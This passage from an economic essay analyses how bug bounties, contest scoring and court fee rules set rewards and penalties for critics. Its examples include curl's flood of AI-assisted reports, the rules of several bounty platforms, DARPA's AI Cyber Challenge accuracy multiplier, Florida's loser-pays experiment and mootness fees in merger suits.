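*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the size of rewards. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme. The maximum for a flaw in the most important group of products (Tier 0) went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important group did not change. The researchers, most of them at Google, examined 957 bugs that 487 people had found between January 2023 and December 2024. They stopped there because in 2025 AI tools became popular and other companies raised their rewards. They compared these bugs with 367 from two Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed.

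The number of bugs rose 37%, from 35.4 a month to 48.3. In the comparison programmes it rose 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5.

The researchers also calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google paid. If the average reward and the number of bugs both double, the elasticity is 1.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
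|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Tier describes the product under attack and severity describes the attack itself. "High merit" marks reports that Google's reviewers considered exceptional.

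Larger rewards seem to have brought in far more of the bugs that Google most wanted. The figure for Tier 0 is very uncertain because the numbers are small. The study's percentages imply about six such bugs in the 18 months before the change and twenty in the six months after. The interval for high-merit bugs runs from well below 1 to well above it. Only the severity estimate is fairly precise, and it is low. Google more than tripled what it paid for serious bugs and received about 50% more of them.

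There are other reasons for caution. The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% even though their reward tables stayed the same, so average payments can change a lot for reasons other than price. A test for a sudden jump in the total number of bugs in July 2024 was inconclusive, with an estimate of 10 more a month and an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The increase in the total also disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed bugs in Google's cloud services, though the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. Cloud bugs made up roughly 40% of the programme, and Google gave its cloud services their own bounty in October 2024, which may have attracted attention.

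Researchers divided their time much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks predicts. The share of bugs in Tier 2, the second-lowest tier, fell by about half after the change, which suggests that people moved to targets that paid better. Experienced participants found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before. The number of newcomers each month did not rise noticeably, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs by accident and barely respond to the price, while a few professionals look for the bugs that pay most.

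None of this measures noise, because the 957 bugs are what remained after Google's engineers rejected invalid reports and merged duplicates. According to the paper, most reports lead to no bug. If the total number of reports rose by more than 37%, the programme's precision fell, and its reviewers may have wasted a great deal of time to get the extra bugs. Google presumably has monthly counts of rejected reports, and publishing them would make this a much better test of whether higher rewards attract noise.

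### Why reviewers reject reports

Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne's customers had made public, including 180 about curl. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of them and rejected 1,400, or 14%. In curl's own record, about 85% of reports were not vulnerabilities. Part of the gap probably comes from which reports become public, so the 14% is a poor guide to how much noise a bounty attracts.

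The reasons for rejection are more useful. Zheng and colleagues listed those they found in reports of information disclosure (flaws that reveal something a program should keep private), but they do not say how often each reason occurred. Information disclosure was the most common type, with 931 reports.

Some of the rejected reports described problems that reviewers could not reproduce, or whose consequences the sender had not shown. Others repeated earlier reports. One, closed as spam, reused a demonstration that someone else had published.

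Many of the remaining reasons apply to reports that are true. A sender finds a password in a public file, but it is a placeholder that opens nothing. Another reports that a website reveals its version number, which is no secret. Others report odd behaviour that the developers chose on purpose, or a fault in another company's software. In one case a website did reveal the location of its files, but the reviewer took no action because the site was outside the programme's scope. Most of these are nitpicks by the definitions used for the hospital plan.

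People can agree on the facts about a flaw and still disagree about whether it matters. In March 2022 someone reported that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop by closing a connection in the middle of a message. The bug was real, and Stenberg called it terribly annoying. But a server can always keep curl waiting forever by sending nothing, so the bug seriously affected only programs that already allowed endless transfers. Stenberg decided that it was an ordinary bug and not a vulnerability, though the reporter disagreed, so he fixed it and paid no reward.

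A critic cannot always tell from the software alone which weaknesses its owner knows about and accepts, and the same would be true of the hospital's plan. If the hospital has already decided to tolerate a day without access to old X-rays, objecting to that step wastes time. The reviewer could prevent such objections by giving the critic a list of accepted risks.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the triage. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have scored by calling every report valid. Many of its mistakes involved plausible reports that were out of scope, or reports that relied on screenshots and videos it could not view.

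Giving GPT-5 the list of products in scope did not help much. Showing it similar past reports, along with the reasons for any rejections, raised the share of invalid reports it caught from 29% to 86% in the information-disclosure group. But about four in ten of the reports it then marked invalid were valid. A project that let GPT-5 reject reports without human review would discard reports of real flaws, but the project could use the model to decide which reports to read first.

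### Too many real flaws

Critics whose reports are mostly correct can still overwhelm the people who have to act on them. For each confirmed vulnerability, curl's team has to work out when the bug first appeared, write a fix and a detailed public warning, and discuss both with the reporter, none of which is needed for a false report. In May 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was spending almost all his working days on security reports.

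The Internet Bug Bounty stopped paying in 2026 for a similar reason. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne, which runs the bounty, said that AI was helping people find flaws faster and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted" in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Paying for more discoveries makes little sense when projects don't have time to fix the flaws already reported. A month earlier, Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its bounty for open-source software.

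Node.js had paid rewards through the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016, but the rewards ended when the funder stopped paying for them. Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties* explains that a volunteer project has no budget to replace the money. Node.js still takes reports through HackerOne. It is a slightly better test than curl of what happens when payment ends, because it did not change its reporting site at the same time. Comparing the share of reports confirmed before and after the pause would be informative, though the rapid improvement in AI tools would complicate the result.

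curl tried closing the door for a while. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its developers went on holiday or caught up on other work. They expected a backlog in August, but *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* records only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. A week later the rate was still low, and Stenberg banned a reporter whose AI had badly misled him, an incident that he describes in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*.

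The lull did not last. On 14 October curl released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, a quarter as many as the bounty had turned up in total. One was the flaw the Anthropic employee had reported in September. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, but only under conditions that would be very hard to arrange. The team considered the flaw serious enough to bring the release forward (Stenberg, 2026).

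Most of the other reports were about much smaller problems. In October, Stenberg complained that AI models kept finding combinations of settings that made curl misbehave but that hardly anyone would use. If the curl team assigns a CVE to one of these, security teams around the world have to respond, and no user is any safer. If the team ignores the report, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign the CVE. The team had spent its time in 2025 refuting invented flaws, and was now spending much of it on real flaws that barely mattered.

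Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Reports of more serious flaws stay private. Attackers can now read about the lesser flaws before users receive a fix, which Stenberg regrets but considers unavoidable. He also intends to reject more reports on the grounds that the flaw does not hurt any real user.

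## Which rules keep bad reports out, and what do they cost?

curl stopped paying for reports, but many other bounty programmes have kept their rewards and made careless reports more expensive to send. Ideally, a rule would stop every report that isn't worth a reviewer's time and let through all the others. We can calculate what such a rule would have to charge.

### A penalty of the right size

The critic files an objection when its chance of being real is above his filing threshold, (c + f) ÷ (b + f). The reviewer wants it only when that chance is above t ÷ V, the cost of checking it divided by the value of learning about a real flaw. They agree when

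(c + f) ÷ (b + f) = t ÷ V

Multiplying out gives V × (c + f) = t × (b + f), and solving for f gives

f = (t × b − c × V) ÷ (V − t)

Suppose a real flaw in the hospital plan is worth $1,000 to the reviewer and an objection costs her $100 to check. Checking is worthwhile for her if the objection has at least a 10% chance of being right. The critic spends $1 to write an objection and earns a $100 bounty if it is right. A penalty of (10,000 − 1,000) ÷ 900, or $10, for a wrong objection gives him the same threshold, because he breaks even when his chance of being right is 11 ÷ 110, or 10%.

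The penalty is much smaller than the $100 she wastes on a false objection because his reward for a real one is also much smaller than its value to her. If the hospital raised the bounty to $1,000, the right penalty would be $110. A programme that pays more must also penalise mistakes more, or it will receive more objections that are unlikely to be right.

If an objection cost $10 to write, the right penalty would be zero, because that cost alone would deter people from submitting objections that are unlikely to be right. This may be why bounties worked for years with almost no penalties. When AI cuts the cost of writing to ten cents, a penalty of $11 restores the 10% threshold.

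This assumes a critic who can afford to lose the money, does not mind risk and trusts the reviewer's judgement. A poor critic may not be able to pay. If the hospital took a $100 deposit with each objection, a critic with 20 objections would have to go without $2,000 until the reviewer had dealt with them, even if he was nearly certain of every one.

A critic who dislikes risk will hold back objections that the reviewer wants. If losing $10 bothers him as much as gaining $20 would please him, he needs to be 17.5% sure (21 ÷ 120) that an objection is real before he sends it, instead of 10%. A critic who doesn't mind risk but expects the reviewer to reject 30% of real objections by mistake needs to be 14.3% sure. One who is both cautious and distrustful needs to be 25% sure. He would have most reason to worry about objections that are hard to follow, such as the one about the laboratory link,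 which involves two separate steps. The hospital could lower the penalty to reassure him, but then bolder critics would send more noise.

### The rules that programmes use

Since May 2026 GitHub has required a working demonstration of each flaw reported to its own bounty programme. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, a report is incomplete if it says that something "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. People may use AI tools, but they must check the output before sending it. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Firefox's developers now pay only for flaws that come with a simple, repeatable test.

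Requiring a demonstration raises c most when the flaw does not exist, because nobody can honestly demonstrate it, so it filters out bad reports better than a fee that everyone pays. But some real flaws are difficult or dangerous to demonstrate. The security company GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet, and reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. At the hospital, a critic could run step 23 on a few made-up patients to show that their typed allergies disappear, but he could not run a test to show that the plan gives nurses too little time to learn the new system.

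Cantina, a platform for reviewing cryptocurrency software, lets programmes require a deposit. In Cantina's example, the critic deposits $100 and gets it back if his report is valid or if the reviewer rejects it as out of scope. Cantina keeps the money if the report is "low-effort or AI-generated". An honest mistake should therefore cost him nothing. If he expects to lose the deposit on one in ten of his rejected reports, his average penalty per rejected report is $10, which is the right amount in the hospital example.

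It is hard to decide which reports deserve it. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* warns that nobody can identify AI-written reports precisely, and that some of the best research now uses AI. A careful critic who drafts with a chatbot might reasonably fear losing his $100. The Ethereum Foundation avoids this judgement by making everyone destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency with each report and giving no refunds. But that charge adds to c, so people who report real flaws pay it too.

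Other programmes limit how many reports critics can send instead of charging for them. Immunefi, another cryptocurrency platform, allows newcomers one report every 24 hours until they earn their first reward, as Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) note in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Under a cap, a critic who sends a report that is unlikely to hold up gives up the chance to send a better one in its place. Critics therefore don't need money to take part, but they do need to judge which of their objections are best and send those first.

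The right cap on reports is hard to choose because it depends on how many flaws the plan has, which nobody knows in advance. For the critic with 58 possible objections, 50 of them long shots, a cap of eight would give the reviewer exactly the ones she wants. A cap of two would also block six objections worth $90 to her, and a cap of 60 would block nothing. Caps also delay good reports. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a newcomer who finds three in one day may lose the bounty for the third while he waits to report it. He could open more accounts, but Immunefi bans every account of anyone it catches doing so.

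Many programmes raise the cap on submissions for people whose earlier reports were valid. In Code4rena's contests, many people examine the same code. Its *Signal metrics* defines a person's signal as the share of their high- and medium-risk submissions that were valid. Someone with no record, or a signal below 0.2, may make one submission per contest. The limit is two for a signal between 0.2 and 0.4, and ten above that. People who prove their identity and file tax details get higher limits, or no limit if their signal is at least 0.4. A signal that high also exempts them from the runnable proof that Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* require for serious flaws in some contests.

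HackerOne lets each programme set a minimum score. According to *Restricted from Submissions*, people below the minimum get three trial reports to use across all the programmes whose minimum they don't meet. After the third, they must wait up to 90 days, unless a programme confirms one of their reports, which restores all three immediately. GitHub adopted a minimum in July 2026. Node.js went further and accepted no reports from newcomers without a score.

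HackerOne also keeps a reputation score, which rises by 7 points for a confirmed report and falls by 5 for one that is not applicable or 10 for spam. Someone who cared only about points would want to be at least 42% sure that a report would be confirmed before risking a "not applicable". But a new account starts with 100 points and its score cannot go below zero, so a person who plans to abandon the account has little to lose.

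Starting in July 2023, Sherlock, which also ran code contests, instead withheld rewards from people with too few valid reports or too low a share of valid reports. This lowers b for newcomers, who may have to do good work for some time before they are paid. Sherlock has since replaced those contests with what it calls an audit engine.

Rules based on track record can punish a critic for doing what the reviewer wants. She wanted eight of the critic's 58 objections, and on average only two of those eight would be real. His signal would therefore be 0.25, and Code4rena would let him make only two submissions in the next contest, or ten if it had verified his identity. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* is stricter, allowing six reports a week until a person's accuracy is above 50%. A critic who has to protect his average will leave out an objection that is probably wrong, even if it is worth checking.

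In March 2026, Bugcrowd began permanently banning accounts for "submission farming" (sending worthless reports in bulk), after its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. It also reviews accounts that send ten invalid reports in a row, and suspends them for 30 days if the sender used AI without checking its output. The review matters because honest critics can be wrong many times in a row. If each of a critic's objections has a 10% chance of being real, there is a 35% chance that all of the next ten will be wrong.

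A ban costs a successful researcher years of future income, but someone with a new account loses almost nothing, so Bugcrowd also asks for proof of identity after ten invalid reports. It had found that some of the worst offenders appeared to be security firms using many false accounts to collect its verdicts as training data for their own AI systems. They were not after bounties, so lower bounties would not have stopped them. They gained from filing a report whatever the chance that it was right, because an "invalid" verdict was as useful to them as a "valid" one.

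Paying by severity changes b. The table shows the rates GitHub has paid since 27 July 2026. Researchers qualify for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Reports that lead to a small improvement but don't show a significant risk earn GitHub merchandise instead of money. This is a sensible way to treat nitpicks, because it thanks the sender but gives them little reason to look for more.

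Severity-based pay also makes a fixed penalty work better. Suppose the flaw in the hospital plan would cost $15,000 instead of $1,000. The reviewer would want to hear about it even if there were only a 0.7% chance that it was real. With a $100 bounty and a $10 penalty, the critic would keep quiet unless he was at least 10% sure. If the bounty rose in proportion, to $1,500, his threshold would fall to 0.7% (11 ÷ 1,510), the same as the reviewer's.

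The drawback is that critics have a reason to exaggerate. Code4rena tries to discourage this by excluding a submission from the signal calculation if judges downgrade it to low severity. That seems a weak deterrent, because an exaggerated report doesn't lower the critic's score either. Code4rena expects to change the formula.

### Paying critics to check first

The filing threshold is based on a fixed level of confidence, but a critic can often improve his confidence by testing his suspicion. In the early years of bug bounties, many people apparently did not test theirs. Bugcrowd's public programmes marked 34.5% of submissions invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne reported an invalid rate of 54% before it began to tackle the problem in 2015.

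In 2016, Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags built an economic model in which a researcher who suspects a flaw can put effort into validating it. Validation includes reading the programme's rules, showing that the flaw does harm and writing a clear report. The effort falls on the researcher, while much of the benefit goes to the organisation, which has fewer bad reports to process. Oyama and colleagues consider the model the closest earlier attempt to put a price on handling reports.

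In the hospital example, suppose the critic has an objection with a 20% chance of being real, and a $5 test would settle the matter. If he files without testing, he makes $19 on average ($20 in expected bounty minus $1 for writing). If he tests first and files only when the flaw is real, he makes $14.80 on average. So he skips the test to make an extra $4.20, and the reviewer loses $80 on average checking false objections.

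In general he will test when

cost of the test < (1 − p) × (c + f)

The critic will run a test only if it costs no more than he saves by not filing a false objection. With no penalty he would spend at most 80 cents on a test. With the $10 penalty he would spend up to $8.80, so he runs the $5 test. Counting the reviewer's time as well, the test would be worthwhile at any price up to $80.80. The penalty that gives the right filing threshold is therefore too small to make him test as much as he should.

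A penalty of $100 would fix that, but it would raise his threshold to about 50%, and he would stop reporting plausible flaws he couldn't test. To get both decisions about right, the hospital would have to charge $100 for a false objection and pay $900 for a real one. The reviewer would then gain nothing, because a real flaw worth $1,000 would cost her $900 in bounty and $100 in time, and the penalty for a false objection would just cover her wasted time.

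Researchers also differ in how much effort they need to check a report, so a uniform accuracy requirement is too strict for some and too lenient for others. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags proposed a reward scheme meant to let each researcher choose the amount of validation that suits them.

### When rules drive away good critics

In an October 2026 paper, Oyama and colleagues ask whether these rules help the companies that run bounties. They start from a model by Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang, in which honest researchers and criminals race to find the same serious flaws. The company pays a bounty if a researcher finds a flaw first and suffers a breach if a criminal does.

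Oyama and colleagues add two things. One is a cost of taking part, which stands for proof requirements, deposits and the rest. Researchers join until the expected profit from searching only just covers this cost, so stricter rules mean fewer researchers. Criminals never send reports and pay nothing. The other addition is the cost of triage, which they assume rises in line with the researchers' total effort. The company's cost is then

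cost = expected breach damage + bounties paid + (triage burden × researchers' total effort)

The triage burden combines the number of reports produced per unit of effort with the work each report takes to process. It isn't measured in dollars, so the numbers below are useful only for comparison. They show what happens when stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 while the bounty stays the same.

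| Triage burden | Cost with lenient rules | Cost with strict rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

When reports cost nothing to process, strict rules only do harm, because criminals face less competition and more often find flaws first. As the processing cost rises, the savings on triage offset more of the extra damage. The company breaks even at a processing cost of about 0.211 and gains from strict rules above that.

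Companies with more to lose need a heavier burden before strict rules pay. The break-even point falls to 0.118 if a breach costs a third as much and rises to 0.849 if it costs a little over three times as much. (In the second case the strict rules drive every researcher away, and they still look better only because processing all the reports has become more expensive than having no programme.)

A platform might not notice the damage, because statistics on the average researcher would improve while the group as a whole found less. The remaining researchers have fewer rivals and search harder, so each one's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

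By contrast, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from strict rules with the paper's main set of numbers. If it wants fewer researchers, it can lower the bounty and save money, whereas strict rules make researchers more expensive to attract. At a triage burden of 0.2, its best response to the new rules is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. It keeps 42% of its researchers, but its total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Above a burden of about 0.3, its best bounty attracts nobody, and the programme in effect closes. Stricter rules can help if the cost of taking part is so low that researchers would come even for no bounty, because the company then has no bounty left to cut.

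The model leaves out spam, the main reason for the rules, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. All its reports come from skilled researchers looking for serious flaws. It therefore gives better support to the claim that strict rules have a hidden drawback than to the claim that they do more harm than good. The break-even point also depends on the assumed profit from crime. With more plausible values for how often criminals get to a flaw first, it lies between 0.03 and 0.20, so strict rules would help more companies than the table shows. Losing researchers also matters less if they and criminals mostly look for different flaws.

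The paper also gives companies a test they can apply without knowing their triage burden. Strict rules have certainly helped if

savings on triage and bounties > cost of a breach × fall in valid serious reports

Suppose a rule saves a company $60,000 but leads to two fewer serious reports. In the worst case, criminals find both unreported flaws, so the company can be sure it gained only if a breach costs less than $30,000. If a breach costs more, this comparison can't show whether the company gained.

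If a rule discourages a critic from reporting a material flaw in the hospital's plan and nobody else reports it, the hospital will carry out the flawed step, and the worst outcome will usually follow. The plan will erase the database at step 58, for example, even if no criminal ever finds the flaw.

### A contest that took points away for wrong answers

The American defence research agency DARPA tested a penalty on AI systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. A system earned up to two points for an input that made a program crash and up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw. Both rewards shrank by as much as half as time ran out.

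DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) multiplies a system's points on each piece of software by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by all accurate and inaccurate ones. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, print (1 − r) ÷ 4 in place of the fourth power, which would double the penalty at 50% accuracy.

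Suppose a system has made nine accurate submissions worth 36 points, along with some wrong ones, and is considering one more patch worth six points. The last column shows how likely the patch has to be right for the system to gain by submitting it.

| Accuracy so far | Multiplier | Points kept out of 36 | Threshold for one more patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 36.0 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 33.8 | 7.7% |
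| 20% | 0.5904 | 21.3 | 6.1% |

A system loses almost nothing for its first few mistakes, so it can take some chances. As its accuracy falls, the threshold rises to around 8%, then drops a little because a system that is usually wrong has fewer points left to lose. Even at 20% accuracy, a random guess would not be worthwhile.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. Before penalties, the security companies Theori and Trail of Bits had about 227 and 220 points. Theori then lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, leaving them with 210.7 and 219.4. The penalty moved Theori from second place to third.

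Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 79.2% for Trail of Bits. Most of Theori's wrong submissions came in bursts on a few pieces of software, which Zhang and colleagues think may have happened because the system produced many patches at once and did not remove enough duplicates. Sheng's team tried to prevent this by allowing at most five patches per flaw, but only 23.3% of its patches were accurate and it lost 13.5 points. Team Atlanta finished first with 392.8 points mainly because its system kept running while others broke down, so the penalty did not decide who won.

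DARPA counted only some mistakes against a system. It counted a crash report as inaccurate if the organisers could not reproduce the crash, and a patch as inaccurate if it fixed nothing. It did not penalise a second report of a real crash. It also did not penalise a patch that broke some other function of the program, because programmers normally go through several versions before a patch passes every test.

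The contest had a harsher rule for linking a crash to the patch that fixed it. A correct link could earn up to four points, and an incorrect one could lose as many. When the reward and penalty are equal (f = b) and c is close to zero, a link is worth filing only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. The teams got 91 of 99 links right, but this was fairly easy because most systems had written the patch in response to that crash.

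Caution also meant fewer points. The organisers sent each system 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false, and asked whether each was correct. Trail of Bits' system answered only when it had found a crash that matched the report. It gave one correct answer and earned one point. A team called 42-b3yond-6ug had a language model judge all 13, got ten right and earned 9.7 points. Its penalties for the entire contest came to just 0.3 points. Trail of Bits' system also stopped working properly partway through, so its caution may not explain all of the difference.

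## What have courts learned from paying lawyers to object?

Courts have handled paid accusations for far longer than software companies have. A claimant accuses someone of wrongdoing, the defendant has to spend money answering, and a judge or jury decides who is right. Much depends on who pays the lawyers. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under the English rule, which most Western countries follow, the loser also pays the winner's reasonable legal costs.

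Many American claimants hire a lawyer for a contingency fee, which is a share of the money if the claim succeeds and nothing if it fails. The usual share is one-third, according to Gryphon (2017).

### When a weak claim is worth filing

In 1982 the economist Steven Shavell worked out when a claimant who does not mind risk will sue under each rule. Call p his chance of winning, J the award, C his own legal costs and D the defendant's. Under the American rule he sues when

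p × J > C

and under the English rule he sues when

p × J > (1 − p) × (C + D)

In the first case, he pays his own lawyer whether he wins or loses. In the second, he pays nothing if he wins and both sides' costs if he loses.

Suppose a patient could sue his doctor for $200,000, and a trial would cost each of them $40,000. The patient has a 25% chance of winning, so the award is worth $50,000 to him on average. Under the American rule, he pays only his own $40,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead on average, so he sues. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, so he has a 75% chance of owing $80,000, or $60,000 on average. He would lose $10,000 on average, so he doesn't sue.

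The plaintiff would sue if his chance of winning were at least 20% under the American rule, C ÷ J, or about 29% under the English rule, (C + D) ÷ (J + C + D), where J is the judgment, C is his own legal bill and D is the other side's. The second formula is the same as the critic's filing threshold, with the other side's legal bill as the penalty.

The English rule also encourages some claims. If the patient had a 90% chance of winning just $30,000, suing would lose him $13,000 on average under the American rule and gain him $19,000 under the English one. In general, the English rule makes suing more attractive when the plaintiff's chance of winning is above D ÷ (C + D), or 50% here. The penalties in bug bounties also deter weak reports, but they don't make strong ones easier to send.

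A contingency fee shifts the decision to the lawyer. If she has to spend $40,000 to win a third of $200,000, she needs a 60% chance of success to break even, so she would turn this patient away. But most claims never reach a trial. A doctor facing $40,000 in legal costs might pay $20,000 to end a claim he is sure he would win. The lawyer's third of that is about $6,700, a good return on a few hours of work.

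### Florida's loser-pays experiment

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985, hoping to reduce the number of weak ones. Claimants dropped 54% of claims after the early exchange of evidence, compared with 44% under the American rule.

Nobody assessed the merit of the dropped claims, so the evidence that they were weak comes from the claims that remained. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that the remaining claimants won more often at trial, received larger awards and settled for more money. They concluded that the overall quality of the claims must have improved.

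Larger settlements alone would not prove this. Suppose the patient and the doctor agree that the patient has an 80% chance of winning his $200,000, and they split the savings from avoiding a trial. The standard model in Helland and Yoon (2014), *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, gives a settlement of $160,000 under the American rule and $184,000 under the English rule. The claim is equally strong under both rules, but under the English rule the doctor pays $24,000 more to avoid a trial that would probably leave him paying for the patient's lawyer.

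Trial results are better evidence, but the rule may also change which claims reach a trial. Suppose the patient puts his chance of winning at 70% and the doctor puts it at 35%. Under the American rule, the patient would accept anything above $100,000 and the doctor would pay up to $110,000, so they can settle. Under the English rule, the patient wants at least $116,000 and the doctor will pay no more than $98,000, because each expects the other to pay the legal bills. They go to trial, and both spend money on a dispute they would otherwise have settled.

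Helland and Yoon dealt with this by calculating the smallest and largest effects that different patterns of settlement could have produced. They used Florida's records of malpractice claims, which insurers had to report whether or not anyone went to court. In their draft, they found higher median awards at trial and higher settlements, but no clear change in the defence's legal costs. The result for settlements did not hold under the most extreme assumptions about which claims settled, yet the abstract of the published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, reports only the rise in settlements. The Florida evidence therefore suggests that the rule removed weak claims, but it does not show how many good claims the rule also removed.

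Florida's doctors had pushed for the rule, but by 1985 they were pressing for its repeal. Their association complained that it had greatly increased legal spending, and pointed to a 1983 case in which a doctor faced a multi-million-dollar bill for the other side's lawyers. The law also excused insolvent losing parties, so it did little to discourage people with no money to lose, and a doctor who won could not always collect.

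### Merger suits and the market for trivial disclosures

The closest match to paying a critic for nitpicks comes from company mergers. When a public company agrees to be sold, its shareholders usually vote on the deal, and the company sends them a document describing it. For years, law firms would find a shareholder to represent, sue on behalf of all the shareholders and claim that the document left something out. The company would add a few details and pay the firm's fee. In return it received a release, in which the shareholders gave up their right to sue over the deal later. Lawyers call this a disclosure-only settlement, because the shareholders received extra information but no money.

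The law firm earned a fee for little work, and the company bought cheap protection against more serious suits. A shareholder with a real complaint about the price could lose the right to raise it because someone else had complained about a footnote. Lawyers challenged fewer than half of deals worth over $100 million in 2005, but more than nine in ten by 2014.

A judge had to approve each settlement, because it bound shareholders who had taken no part in the suit. But both sides wanted approval, so the judge seldom heard anyone argue that the new details were worthless. In January 2016 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about large American companies, rejected one of these settlements in *Trulia*, a case about the sale of one property website to another. The lawyers had wanted up to $375,000 for some extra detail about a bank's valuation of the companies. The court said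 that from then on it would expect any new disclosure to be "plainly material" and any release to be narrow.

Later that year Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, threw out another disclosure-only settlement, this one for $370,000, and called such litigation a "racket". The share of deals that lawyers challenged fell at first, from 84% in 2015 to 64% in the first half of 2016, according to figures from the consultancy Cornerstone cited by the law firm Smith Anderson. Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2018), in *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation*, also found an initial drop after Delaware made these suits harder to win and less profitable.

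Then the suits moved to federal courts. Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2019), in *Mootness Fees*, report that in 2018 lawyers went to federal court over 77% of the deals they challenged, up from 4% in 2014. Overall, they were again challenging roughly four in five large deals.

The suits also began to end differently. The company adds some details to its document, the lawyer says the complaint is now moot (no longer worth deciding) and drops the suit, and the company pays the lawyer a "mootness fee". The company no longer gets a release, but it avoids a dispute that might delay the vote. Because dropping the suit doesn't bind other shareholders, a judge usually has nothing to approve. In the cases Cain and colleagues studied, nobody had received such a fee in 2014. By 2018 dropping the suit for a fee was the usual outcome in federal court.

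Some judges have refused to allow such payments. In 2019 a federal judge in Chicago ordered lawyers to return $322,500 that the drug company Akorn had paid them after they dropped their suits. DealLawyers.com's *Mootness Fees* (2019) reports that a federal court in Delaware rejected a fee the same year because the new information the company disclosed did shareholders no good. But courts do not typically review these payments, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Many lawyers have since stopped bringing such suits as class actions, and some just write to the company to ask for more disclosure and a fee.

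Delaware's standard separated material disclosures from nitpicks well, but it didn't stop the nitpicks, because lawyers could take them to another court and companies would pay for them without asking any court. Cain and colleagues therefore want federal judges to review every mootness fee and allow fees only for material corrections. Some courts now accept disclosures that are immaterial but might be helpful, a standard that would let most nitpicks through.

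The hospital could make the same mistake if its reviewer rejects trivial objections but another manager pays critics to withdraw them before she sees them.

### Objectors who sell their silence

In some lawsuits, the court invites criticism of a proposed plan. A class action combines the claims of many people, often thousands of customers who each lost a small amount. If their lawyers reach a settlement with the company, a judge must decide whether it is fair to everyone. The lawyers and the company both want her to approve it, so she hears little against it unless a class member objects. She is much like the hospital's reviewer, and the objector acts as the critic.

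Good objectors find serious flaws. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out a settlement over glucosamine pills that would have given customers about $865,000 and their lawyers about $1.9 million. Theodore Frank, a lawyer who campaigns against unfair settlements, had objected to it.

Other objectors made money by causing delay. An objector who loses can appeal, which may hold up the settlement for a year or more. Suppose the lawyers are waiting for a $9 million fee. At 8% interest, a year's delay costs them $720,000, so they save money by paying the objector $50,000 to drop his appeal. They would pay about the same whether his objection was strong or weak.

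When objectors can be paid to withdraw, their reward no longer depends on accuracy, because an objector can collect even if he has no chance of being right. The practice can also hide real flaws, because an objector with a good complaint may accept payment to drop it before a judge rules on it.

Since December 2018, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 has barred anyone from paying an objector to withdraw an objection or drop an appeal unless the judge approves the payment after a hearing. The rule still allows reasonable payments, so an objector whose complaint led the parties to improve the settlement can ask for his costs. Objections must also give specific grounds and state whether they apply to the whole class or only part of it.

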